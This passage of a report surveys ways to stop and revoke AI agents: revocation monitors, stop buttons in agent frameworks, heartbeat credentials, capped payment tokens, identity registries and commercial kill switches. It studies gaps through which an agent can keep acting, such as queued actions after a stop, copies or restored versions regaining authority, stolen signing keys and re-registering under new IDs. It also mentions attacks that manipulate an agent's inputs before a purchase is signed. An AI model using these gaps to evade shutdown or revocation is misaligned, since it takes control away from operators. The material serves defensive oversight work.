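A gateway is a program that checks an agent's calls before passing them to a tool. Liu and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that gateways accepted calls after a receiver had stored the revocation. They divide the process into six stages.

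| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the agent and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold, and they prove that records ending at C3 can't show whether it is complete. Two cases can have identical records up to C3, but in the first every gateway then refuses the agent, while in the second one gateway misses the update and lets a call through. Anyone who has only those records must give the same answer in both cases, so a report of success would be wrong in the second.

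Their monitor collects the missing evidence:

1. The operator registers the gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the observation period.
2. Each gateway sends a receipt when it begins refusing the agent.
3. The monitor compares the receipts with separate records of changes to files and databases.
4. When the period ends, it reports that the revocation is complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. A late receipt cannot erase a violation.

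The researchers tested the monitor on eight cases, only one of which was a genuine completion. The monitor gave no false reports of success, while treating a stored message as completion gave seven and relying on gateway receipts gave five. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the test checks the monitor's logic more than its accuracy in practice. They ran their main gateway experiment on two separate sets of 16 rented Amazon servers, with 30 rounds on each set. Both sets gave the same result, and the gateways refused every call once the researchers restored the broken link.

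The researchers compared ways of repairing missed messages only in simulation. When the simulated operator withheld a fifth of the messages, an average of 50.5 revoked calls per gateway got through if gateways regularly fetched a log, compared with 0.9 if they used a separate repair route. When the operator withheld half, the repair route needed more messages than the preset limit allowed.

The monitor can report only on gateways that the operator has registered. If the agent queued a payment at a firm whose gateway isn't registered, the monitor could report completion and the firm could still send the money.

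### Stop buttons in agent software

Even inside a single program, a stop command may not stop everything. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build agents. Small test programs recorded exactly when each action took effect, without using an AI model:

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| An action runs while the agent waits for a person's approval | All five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
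| An action runs after the program reports a cancellation | All six, with at least one kind of tool |
| An action runs after the program reports a timeout | Three; a fourth reports the timeout only after the action finishes |
| An action runs twice after a pause | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph |

The first failure happens because frameworks run several actions in parallel. The request for approval pauses only one branch of the program, so another branch may already have sent an email by the time the person clicks "reject".

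Khan then ran four AI models through LangGraph on tasks likely to trigger this failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the pause. The failure seems much rarer in ordinary work. In a standard set of customer-service tasks, two models produced 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval. None of these batches paired that action with a harmless lookup, which was the combination Khan had mainly studied, but GPT-4o sometimes put two consequential actions in one batch. The models were older than today's best, so the rates may have changed.

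Other controls have similar gaps, according to a comparison of several systems in *Airlock* (2026). Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, lets an operator cancel one task at a time but does not guarantee that the cancellation will work. CrewAI, an agent framework, has limits on time and repetitions but no stop command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a stop also withdraw open approval requests and halt any helper agents. One of the stop tests reported in that paper failed once in ten runs, and the cause is still unknown.

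Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve each action just before it takes effect. The agent's software submits the action with a label for the run (one execution of the agent's task) and a label for the action itself. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released the same action, refuse the duplicate.
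3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an effect during the pause. In a separate test, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, with a typical delay of about one millisecond.

These results depend on every action going through SoundGate. A developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it, so Khan also configured the operating system to block the tools from reaching any other network address. SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to a bank.

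### Which agents should lose their permissions

When an operator withdraws one agent's permission, some of that agent's sub-agents may still have permission from another source. Suppose the importer's stock agent and billing agent both give work to a shared payments agent. If the importer stops the stock agent, the payments agent should still be able to pay the billing agent's invoices.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegation as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. Let G be the whole graph, e the arrow that the operator removes, and reach(G) the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by some chain of arrows. The agents that should lose their permissions are:

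T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so the formula selects the agents that had authorisation before the removal but have none afterwards. A computer finds them by searching the graph twice, once with the arrow and once without it.

Simpler methods stop too many agents or too few. Stopping everything below the removed arrow would shut down the payments agent even though the billing agent still authorises it. Stopping only the agents in one company's registry would miss a sub-agent at another company.

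A system that removes several arrows at once can also miss agents if it calculates the effect of each removal separately and then combines the results. The payments agent keeps its permission if the system removes only the stock agent's arrow or only the billing agent's, but loses it if the system removes both. Combining the two separate results therefore stops nobody. In simulations on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases.

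The main test ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph. The researchers recorded who delegated to whom, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals on those records. Stopping everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation was correct in 35.7% of cases, and limiting the stop to one company's registry was correct in 49.0%. VERA was correct every time, partly because its own formula defines the correct answer.

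The formula applies only when permission from any one source is enough, so it doesn't fit a payment that needs two approvals. It also doesn't account for how quickly services learn of a revocation. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed evidence took roughly half a second.

### Cutting off everything from the root

VERA identifies who should lose permission but doesn't cancel jobs those agents have already started. Zhu and Wang's method covers both. Their "root" is the original source of an agent's authority, such as the importer's instruction to buy stock:

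1. A central ledger retires the current version of the root's authority and lists every handoff of work still in transit. Nobody can now issue new permissions under that version.
2. The system finds every credential, task, timer and queued job that depends on the retired version.
3. Each service puts up a "fence", a rule that refuses any new action under it.
4. The services account for each handoff as accepted, refused or expired.
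5. Each service signs a report of what remains and what it had accepted before its fence went up.
6. A coordinator combines the reports into one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

"Quiescent" means that nothing can use the retired authority to start another effect. If a service doesn't report, the verdict remains indeterminate however long the coordinator waits. A shared agent may continue only if the system explicitly moves its work to another valid source of authority.

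Step 4 is necessary because a job can be in transit between two services while both correctly report that they have no work. Likewise, an order could still be on its way to one of the importer's suppliers even if all their queues were empty.

The method requires the operator to know every service the agent could reach. Each service must also keep reliable records and check its fence just before carrying out an action. Many outside companies offer no such check. A commercial bank, for example, might cancel a scheduled transfer on request but not send the signed evidence the coordinator needs.

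Zhu and Wang tested the protocol only on one computer, with harmless records instead of real payments. In each main trial, a worker scheduled an action, received a cancellation, acknowledged it and then attempted the action anyway. The action went through in two trials that relied on cancellation alone and in one that retired the root's authority without a fence. It was blocked in two trials with a fence and in separate tests involving a restart and a program with out-of-date information. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, which supports the protocol's logic but doesn't show how long the process would take across real companies. An IETF draft, a proposal submitted to the internet's standards body, also calls for revocation to pass down a delegation chain in real time.

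### Credentials that lapse without a regular signal

A revocation message can get lost, so another approach is to make permission expire unless somebody keeps renewing it. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a system in which a parent agent sends its sub-agents a signed "heartbeat" at regular intervals. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to its sub-agents.
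2. A sub-agent that wants to use a service receives a random number from it.
3. The sub-agent signs the random number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is no more than three periods old, that the right parent signed it and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can check a heartbeat without contacting anyone. When the parent stops, its sub-agents soon run out of fresh heartbeats. The longest they can continue is:

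maximum age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a ten-second interval and a clock error of one second, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake tested this on groups of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. After the parent stopped, five agents with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, services refused all 48 descendants within 16 seconds after the root agent shut down. These tests used shorter time settings, with a limit of 20 seconds.

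The paper calls its 40-second limit a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, but it compares that limit with a one-hour token that remains valid until it expires. In ERNW's tests, Microsoft's warning system made some services refuse a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds. The main advantage of heartbeats is that they still expire when such a warning can't get through.

The results for lost messages and for agents passing heartbeats to each other come from simulation. Deochake imitated long-distance connections by adding delays between programs on a test network. Nobody has shown how the system performs across several real data centres.

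Heartbeats help the importer in Case A because the importer can shut down the parent agent. The criminal in Case B would keep the parent running, so services would have to reject the parent's public key instead. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can also produce valid heartbeats, so Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects the key.

### A queued payment, second by second

Suppose the importer's root agent has three sub-agents: one sends emails, one orders from an online shop and one arranges payments. Each makes one request a second. Five seconds before the importer stops the root agent, the payments agent schedules a $2,000 transfer for second 60.

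The table compares heartbeats with a root cut in which each service puts up a fence. The fence times are invented. In the heartbeat column, the payment firm checks permission only when it accepts a transfer.

| Second | Heartbeats | Root cut with fences |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | The payment firm accepts the scheduled transfer | The payment firm accepts the scheduled transfer |
| 0 | The root agent signs its last heartbeat and stops | The ledger retires the root's authority |
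| 1 | All three sub-agents keep working | The email provider refuses the email agent |
| 2 | All three keep working | The shop refuses the ordering agent |
| 5 | All three keep working | The payment firm refuses the payments agent and cancels the transfer |
| 8 | All three keep working | The coordinator has every report and declares the root quiescent |
| 40 | All services refuse the sub-agents | Nothing changes |
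| 60 | The payment firm sends $2,000 | The payment firm has nothing to send |

The sub-agents get about 120 more requests through with heartbeats and about eight with fences. If the transfer had been due at second 3, neither design would have stopped it.

If a broken connection kept the root cut from reaching the payment firm, the payments agent could continue until its token expired, and the $2,000 would leave at second 60. With heartbeats, the firm would still refuse new requests after second 40. An operator could therefore use fences for speed and heartbeats as a backup.

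Checking the heartbeat again at second 60 would stop the transfer, but it would complicate ordinary scheduled payments. A payment that an agent arranges on Monday for Friday carries Monday's heartbeat, which is stale within a minute, so the firm would have to obtain a new one on Friday before sending the money.

### Failing closed or failing open

Each of these designs needs a rule for what to do when a check can't take place. A service that fails closed refuses the action, while one that fails open allows it. SoundGate and Deochake's heartbeats fail closed. *Airlock* notes that CrewAI fails open on some errors in its checks before tool calls.

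Failing closed can stop agents that have done nothing wrong. With Deochake's recommended settings, losing heartbeats for 40 seconds freezes every sub-agent, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. A frozen agent might have removed goods from one warehouse's records but not yet added them to another's. In the simulations, losing 10% of heartbeats caused services to refuse 0.15% of valid requests.

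Operators can reduce these interruptions by sending each heartbeat over two routes or by allowing a grace period. A grace period of three intervals would raise the limit from 40 seconds to 70, which would also give a harmful agent 30 more seconds. Heartbeats that the parent signs in advance involve the same trade-off, because sub-agents can keep using them after the parent stops.

Failing open keeps honest agents working but can leave a harmful one with access until the fault is fixed. Suppose an hour's outage costs the importer $100 if its agents stop, while a harmful agent could steal $2,000 in that hour. If one outage in 1,000 coincides with a theft, failing open costs an average of $2 per outage, far less than stopping the agents. But a criminal who can cause an outage will time it for the theft, and failing open will then cost the importer $2,000.

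The sensible choice therefore depends on the action and on whether an attacker could block the check. The importer could let agents look up prices without a check but require one before they make payments or delete records. Liu and colleagues likewise leave the choice to each application, and suggest that high-impact work could pause until the gateways confirm a revocation.

### Agents that copy or change themselves

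An agent that can copy itself may gain authority without anyone granting it more. If each of two copies keeps the original's $5,000 spending limit, together they can spend $10,000. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats this as a problem of conserving authority when agents are replaced, copied or restored to an earlier version. A payment firm can prevent the increase by applying one limit to the whole group and subtracting each copy's spending from it.

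Restoring an old version of an agent can bring back permissions it has already used. A backup from Monday might contain a single-use payment approval that the agent used on Tuesday. The payment firm can detect a second use if it keeps its own list of used approvals, since the restored agent's memory is unreliable. Numbering each version would also let services refuse an old one after the operator replaces it.

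If many copies of an agent depend on heartbeats from a parent they don't control, stopping the heartbeats can cut them all off at once. The copies may keep running on other machines, but services that check heartbeats will refuse them. If one copy obtains the parent's signing key, it can supply all the others with heartbeats until those services stop trusting the key.

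## Payment tokens that limit what an agent can spend

The controls described so far work only after somebody has noticed the harm. A payment token can limit the loss before then, because its issuer fixes in advance how much an agent may spend, where and until when. In 2026, agents that don't simply use their customer's card number pay in four main ways:

- Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, the card networks' own schemes, replace the card number with a token for a particular agent.
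- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has the user sign "mandates" that state what an agent may buy.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, gives the agent a token for one order from one merchant.
- x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase created, lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins.

These methods overlap, since an AP2 mandate can authorise either a card payment or an x402 payment. They are also at different stages of adoption. x402 reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment of AP2 to test for *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own.

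### One purchase from authorisation to settlement

Suppose the importer in Case A needs packing boxes and lets its agent buy them overnight with the company card, for no more than $200. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits, from a closed mandate, which approves one specific order. The purchase can stop at any of these steps:

1. The importer reviews the limits on a screen that no language model controls and signs two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. It can refuse, or choose a lower cap, fewer merchants or an earlier expiry.
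2. The agent fills a basket and the merchant signs an order for $180. The merchant can decline the sale or make the importer come back to confirm it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this order with its own key. Ordinary software at the agent's provider can check the order and withhold the signature.
4. The company that stores the card, often a digital wallet, checks the order against the limits and issues a payment token. The wallet can refuse, and so can the card network if it takes part.
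5. The merchant checks its copy of the mandates and sends the token to its payment processor. Either company can refuse.
6. The card issuer approves or declines the charge, and can ask the importer to confirm it first.
7. The merchant ships the boxes and later receives the money. It can cancel the order until it ships. After that, the importer needs a refund or a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank.

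AP2 has no message for cancelling the open mandates if the importer changes its mind after step 1. The importer can block the card or ask the wallet to stop issuing tokens. AP2 allows payment firms to invalidate tokens they have already issued, but it doesn't require this or set a deadline. It also recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but this is little help if that software has gone wrong.

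AP2 is designed to treat every language model as a potential attacker, yet it relies on the agent's own software to obey a rule against using the same open mandate for overlapping purchases. Payment firms can reject duplicates but don't have to. An agent with a mandate for one $200 purchase could therefore try to spend it at two merchants at once. Jiang and colleagues found many faults of this general kind, in which every step follows the rules but the overall result is wrong. Using computer-checked models of AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol, they reproduced 46 known or test cases and found 40 new problems.

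Signatures also can't show that the agent understood its task. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated attacks that manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs, so that a valid mandate authorizes a purchase the user never wanted. The spending cap still applies to that purchase.

### Card-network tokens and single-order tokens

A card-network token is easier to cancel than an AP2 mandate. The issuer or the network can suspend or delete the token without replacing the card, so the customer can keep using the card for other purchases. Merchants can accept Mastercard's version through their normal card-payment fields, according to the Legal Context Protocol's documentation, which comes from a separate project.

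Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft standard for proving what a user authorised. When an agent shops alone, the user's signed limits last from 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's signature on each purchase lasts about five minutes. Someone who steals a purchase signature therefore has little time to use it, but a misbehaving agent can keep producing new ones until the user's limits expire.

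Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) tokens are narrower. ACP's *Delegate payment* shows a request for a one-time token that specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The agent can cancel the checkout session before it pays. Some payment processors offer fewer checks than for a normal online purchase. Worldpay, for example, doesn't support 3-D Secure with these tokens, so the card issuer can't use it to ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase.

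Stripe's version is the shared payment token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, "the agent", meaning the business whose Stripe account holds the customer's payment method, can revoke the token at any time. Sellers can't start new payments with a revoked token. A customer who wants to stop a purchase must go through that business or the card issuer. Stripe notifies both the business and the seller when a token is revoked or expires. Some of these tokens allow repeated charges up to a maximum, as the billing company Orb explains, so a subscription can continue until somebody revokes the token.

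### Cancelling an x402 payment

When an agent requests a paid service through x402, the server replies with a price, an address and a time limit. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that exact amount, and a company called a facilitator usually submits it to the blockchain. The stablecoin's contract then checks the signature and moves the coins.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of authorising stablecoin payments on local copies of real contracts. In x402's usual method, the contract enforces the amount, recipient and expiry, but not which order the payment is for or who submits it. Anyone with a copy of the signature can submit the payment, and the same was true of 98.7% of the 26,653 payments sampled on Base, Coinbase's network. The coins still go to the named recipient, but the payer can't reliably cancel by asking the facilitator to delete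 its copy of the signature, because someone else may have one.

Instead, the payer must send a cancellation to the blockchain, and the cancellation works only if the network records it before the payment. Base adds a block about every two seconds, so a person would rarely be quick enough. The cancellation also covers just one signature, and an agent that holds the wallet's key can immediately sign another.

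The wallet's balance therefore limits the total loss, unless the wallet's software enforces a lower limit. The importer's agent has $5,000 in stablecoins and could spend all of it. If the importer instead topped up the wallet with $500 a day, the balance would act as a cap.

Some crypto payments use a standing approval, which lets another address withdraw coins from a wallet later. You et al. found that an unlimited approval doesn't restrict the amount, the recipient or the date. It stays in force until the wallet's owner cancels it, even after the agent has stopped.

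### How the methods compare

| | Card-network token | AP2 mandate | ACP token | x402 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits set by the user, plus the card's own limit | Per payment, with an optional total for repeated payments | Maximum for one order | Exact amount per payment, with no total |
| Expiry | Depends on the scheme; 24 hours to 30 days for the user's limits in Mastercard's draft | Optional; AP2 recommends the shortest practical time | Required | Each signature has an end time |
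| Merchant limit | The user can name approved merchants | The user can name approved merchants | One merchant | One recipient address |
| Who can revoke | Card issuer or network | No procedure for mandates; payment firms may cancel tokens | With Stripe, the agent's business | The payer |
| When revocation takes effect | At the next request for approval | Not specified | With Stripe, at the next attempt to charge | When the blockchain records it, if the payment hasn't gone through |
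| Reversing a completed payment | Refund or chargeback | Depends on the payment method | Refund or chargeback | Only if the recipient sends the money back |

### A $500 daily cap when nobody notices for 36 hours

Suppose the agent in Case A starts ordering useless stock at $400 an hour, and the importer notices after 36 hours. With an ordinary card that has a $20,000 credit limit, the agent has spent $14,400 by then. With a payment token that has a $500 daily cap and expires after seven days, the agent reaches the cap after 75 minutes and can't spend more until the next day.

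With a $500 daily cap, the amount an agent can spend in 36 hours depends on how the issuer defines a day. If the cap resets every 24 hours from the first payment, the 36 hours include two periods, and the agent can spend $1,000. If it resets at midnight and the trouble starts at 6 p.m. on Monday, the agent can spend $500 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, for a total of $1,500.

| Payment method | Loss if the importer notices after 36 hours | Loss if nobody notices |
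|---|---|---|
| Card with a $20,000 limit | $14,400 | $20,000, or more if the importer pays the bill |
| Token, cap resets every 24 hours | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| Token, cap resets at midnight | Up to $1,500 | Up to $4,000 |

The last figure is $4,000 because seven full days can span eight calendar dates. The seven-day expiry makes no difference if the importer notices after 36 hours. A token that expired after one day would have limited the loss to $500, or $1,000 with a midnight reset, but the importer would have to approve a new one every morning.

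AP2 can express something close to this cap. A $500 maximum with daily recurrence allows one payment of up to $500 a day, but not five payments of $100 in one day. The importer can add a total budget of $3,500. To enforce that budget, somebody must keep a running total. If the agent can pay through two wallets, each wallet may count only its own payments. Restricting the mandate to one card avoids this problem.

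A cap on each order limits total spending much less. If the importer's agent could obtain a new $500 single-order token every minute, it would have 2,160 tokens worth $1.08 million after 36 hours. The card's $20,000 limit would stop it after 40 purchases. The company that issues the tokens therefore needs to limit the total as well.

A $500 cap wouldn't stop an agent from buying a $12 web domain for a phishing site, but a list of approved merchants that left out domain sellers would.

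### Getting the money back

A refund is the simplest way to undo an agent's card purchase, but the merchant has to agree and usually wants the goods back. The importer can return boxes more easily than a month of server time that the agent has already used. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) changes little here because its *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment processor.

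The customer can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, but needs a reason that the card network's rules accept. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a purchase may not count as unauthorised if the cardholder gave the agent authority to buy, or appeared to.

Signed mandates could help either side in such a dispute. If the importer approved purchases of up to $200 and the agent spent $500, the importer can use the mandate to show that the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent bought the wrong boxes for $180, the merchant can use the same mandate to argue that the importer agreed to the purchase.

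With x402, neither a bank nor the facilitator can reverse a completed payment. A stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the coins, but that doesn't return them to the payer. An escrow can hold a payment until the merchant has earned it, which leaves time to cancel. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol offers this kind of escrow, but the protocol handled only 0.5% of the payments that You and colleagues sampled.

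### Unfinished standards and missing records

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards, is now working on agent payments. In April 2026, it announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). One working group covers how agents prove their identity and authority, and another is developing payment specifications from the two contributions. Verifiable Intent is still at version 0.1, and Stripe describes its shared payment tokens as a preview.

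AP2's version 0.2, from April 2026, contains several useful ways to refuse a payment. A company that doesn't recognise one of the user's limits must treat the limit as unmet, so the purchase fails closed. The company can also send the purchase back to the user for approval, and it must give the agent a signed receipt that explains any refusal. What AP2 lacks is a procedure for withdrawing authority that a user has already given:

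- a message that revokes or suspends an open mandate;
- a required check of whether a mandate has been revoked;
- a command that stops every mandate belonging to one agent;
- rules for mandates that one agent passes to another, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves out of scope.

The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking-industry standards group, had already criticised version 0.1 of AP2 for having no way to revoke an agent's authority while the agent was running. AP2 can use the Agent2Agent protocol to carry messages, but this doesn't fill the gap. *AgentRFC* (2026) found that Agent2Agent doesn't specify credential revocation either.

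The technology for a revocation check already exists. Longley, Sporny and Steele's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* describes a compact public list that shows whether an issuer has suspended or revoked a credential. If AP2 required wallets to check such a list before issuing a payment token, the importer could stop the box order at step 4.

A complete set of stop commands would not establish who authorised a purchase. Luitel points out that, in the case of the unwanted shirt, the retailer, payment service and agent provider can each have accurate records, yet nothing connects the charge to the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that every company records, linked to a signed statement of what the user approved. The retailer would check that statement at checkout and refuse to sell the shirt.

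AP2 provides some of this evidence but doesn't decide who bears a loss or how long companies must keep records. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records and have authority that can be revoked. It would not expressly require records that connect the different companies. NIST's proposed work on agent identity initially covers agents inside organisations, so it would not resolve the shopper's dispute with the retailer.

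## Registering and suspending agent identities

A payment firm can't cancel all of an agent's mandates unless it knows which ones belong to that agent. Email providers, shops and cloud companies have the same problem. An agent identity is a label for a particular agent, linked to information that other parties can check. If many services recognise the label, its issuer can suspend it once and all of them can then refuse the agent.

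### Identities, models, accounts and credentials

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an ID as a container for an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the agent. The identifier refers to an "instance", roughly one user's running copy of a system and its history. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

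Suppose the importer in Case A runs a stock agent and a billing agent on the same model, and only the stock agent misbehaves. A shop that wants to stop it could block any of these:

| What the shop blocks | Who loses access |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Every agent that gives this name, whoever runs it; the stock agent can give a different one |
| The importer's account | The importer's staff and both agents |
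| One credential | Any program that uses this credential at this shop |
| The stock agent's identity | The stock agent, at this shop and at any other service that acts on the suspension |

A credential can prove an agent's identity but is separate from it, so the importer can replace a stolen key and keep the agent's identity and history. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that a valid credential doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular request.

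### What the record should hold

The importer's record for the stock agent might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | agent-4821 | Lets different services report the same agent |
| Operator | The company's name and an emergency contact | Tells services whom to call |
| Model | Name, version and provider | Shows whether a known fault affects the agent |
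| Tools | Orders mailbox, two suppliers' shops, company card | Shows which firms to warn |
| Permissions | Buy stock, up to $200 an order | Shows whether the agent has exceeded its authority |
| Related agents | Its parent and any sub-agents | Shows what else may need stopping |
| Status | Active | Tells services whether to accept the agent |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used sign-in standard, puts information about an agent's identity and permissions in a signed token. Its sample token allows an email assistant to read and draft email and view a calendar. The token lasts 24 hours, so a service that relied on it alone could miss a suspension for almost a day.

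Other fields can also become outdated. Chan, Kolt and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

### Registered, active, suspended and retired

An identity can be in one of four states:

| State | Meaning | What services should do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The record exists, but the operator has not yet put the agent to work | Refuse requests |
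| Active | The operator has put the agent to work | Accept requests within its permissions |
| Suspended | Somebody has reversibly withdrawn the identity | Refuse requests but keep the agent's settings |
| Retired | The identity has permanently ended | Refuse requests and remove the agent from access lists |

The last two states match the distinction between revocation and de-provisioning in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation. An agent whose credentials have been revoked may still have its registration and its trusted relationships with other services, and it can resume if somebody issues it new credentials. De-provisioning removes the identity from every connected system. The registry should still keep a closed record for investigators and never give the old identifier to another agent.

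Organizations also need a way to retire forgotten agents. Microsoft is previewing an optional policy that warns an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

Copying complicates all of these states. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that a company running agents for users should keep the same ID when a user reloads a saved session, and issue a new ID linked to the old one when a session branches. But a user can break the link by pasting the old session's contents into a new one. The operator of a suspended agent could restart it in the same way, under an ID with no link to the suspended one. To prevent this, the registry would have to suspend the operator's other agents or stop the operator from registering new ones.

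### Linking an agent to a responsible person

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent IDs from two things an ID might contain, identity binding and certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its driver, without necessarily making the name public. Certification provides assurance about an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use.

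The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical agent that recommends films and products across many websites. It malfunctions and spams discussion forums. Each forum blocks the agent and reports its ID to the company that runs the agent, which sees several complaints about the same ID and shuts the agent down. Without a common ID, each forum could revoke its own token, but the agent could move to new forums. The plan depends on the company responding to the reports, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that it might not.

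South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to connect an agent's identity to its user's:

1. The user signs in to an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for people's identities to other services.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent's vendor could do this automatically.
3. The user signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, or where to check whether the user has revoked it.
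4. The agent presents this token to a service. It refers to two others, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent.
5. The service verifies the tokens before granting access.

Because the user and the agent have separate tokens, a provider could suspend the agent without locking the user out.

South's paper for the OpenID Foundation finds that existing standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses, but much less well when an agent crosses into another organisation's systems or passes tasks to other agents. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) still found no widely deployed token format that carried a verifiable delegation chain.

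In May 2026, AI companies, researchers and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. The resulting ten principles for managing agents include "traceable identity", which means giving agents unique, verifiable identifiers and limited credentials that they can't transfer. The identifiers should let others verify an agent, trace its actions and intervene if it causes harm. Under this principle, model developers should report major changes so that operators can check the agent again, and cloud companies should tie credentials to a particular computing environment so that stolen copies don't work elsewhere.

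Governments are at an earlier stage. NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, but its project on agent identity is still a proposal, so marketplaces and websites can't yet require agents to meet a NIST identity standard. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification.

### What commercial kill switches stop

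Several companies already sell ways to suspend agents, but their "kill switches" stop different things. In mid-2026, Okta, which manages sign-ins for businesses, described its switch as a manual procedure. An administrator must disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Okta advised customers who needed a faster response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. It planned to add automatic triggers later.

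On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's access to its models at a gateway between them. The company was still developing controls for devices, cloud systems, identities, business software and browsers, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes a blocked agent as still running but unable to act. This is slightly overstated, because steps already queued could still run.

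Microsoft's Entra Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Each agent has an identifier, a display name and a template called a blueprint. It can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. An agent has no credentials of its own and uses its blueprint to obtain tokens. An administrator can disable one agent or a whole blueprint. Deleting a blueprint removes all the agent identities made from it.

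Administrators can also set rules that block risky agents. Entra checks these rules when an agent requests a token, typically when the old one expires or a serious security event occurs. According to a Microsoft Tech Community post from before the general release, the rules did not apply when a blueprint obtained a token to create new identities, or when an agent exchanged one token for another partway through a task. If an attacker controls the blueprint, disabling one agent may achieve little, because the attacker can create another.

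| Product | What the administrator can block | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | New tokens | Use of existing tokens |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Model access through the gateway | The program, and any model connection outside the gateway |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | New tokens for one agent or a whole blueprint | Use of existing tokens at some services, and access that doesn't depend on Entra |

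Automatic suspension is still uncommon. PYMNTS reports that in a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11% said their organisations automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its permissions. 65% said their organisations had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Entra checks for six kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as a sudden increase in sign-ins, but only after the event. CrowdStrike describes a separate product that revokes an agent's access when its software detects misuse. Such a system could act in seconds, but it could also stop a harmless agent because of a false alarm.

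### Who checks the identity

Suspending an agent's identity can only affect the agent at services that check identities, so how much a suspension achieves depends on where the agent operates.

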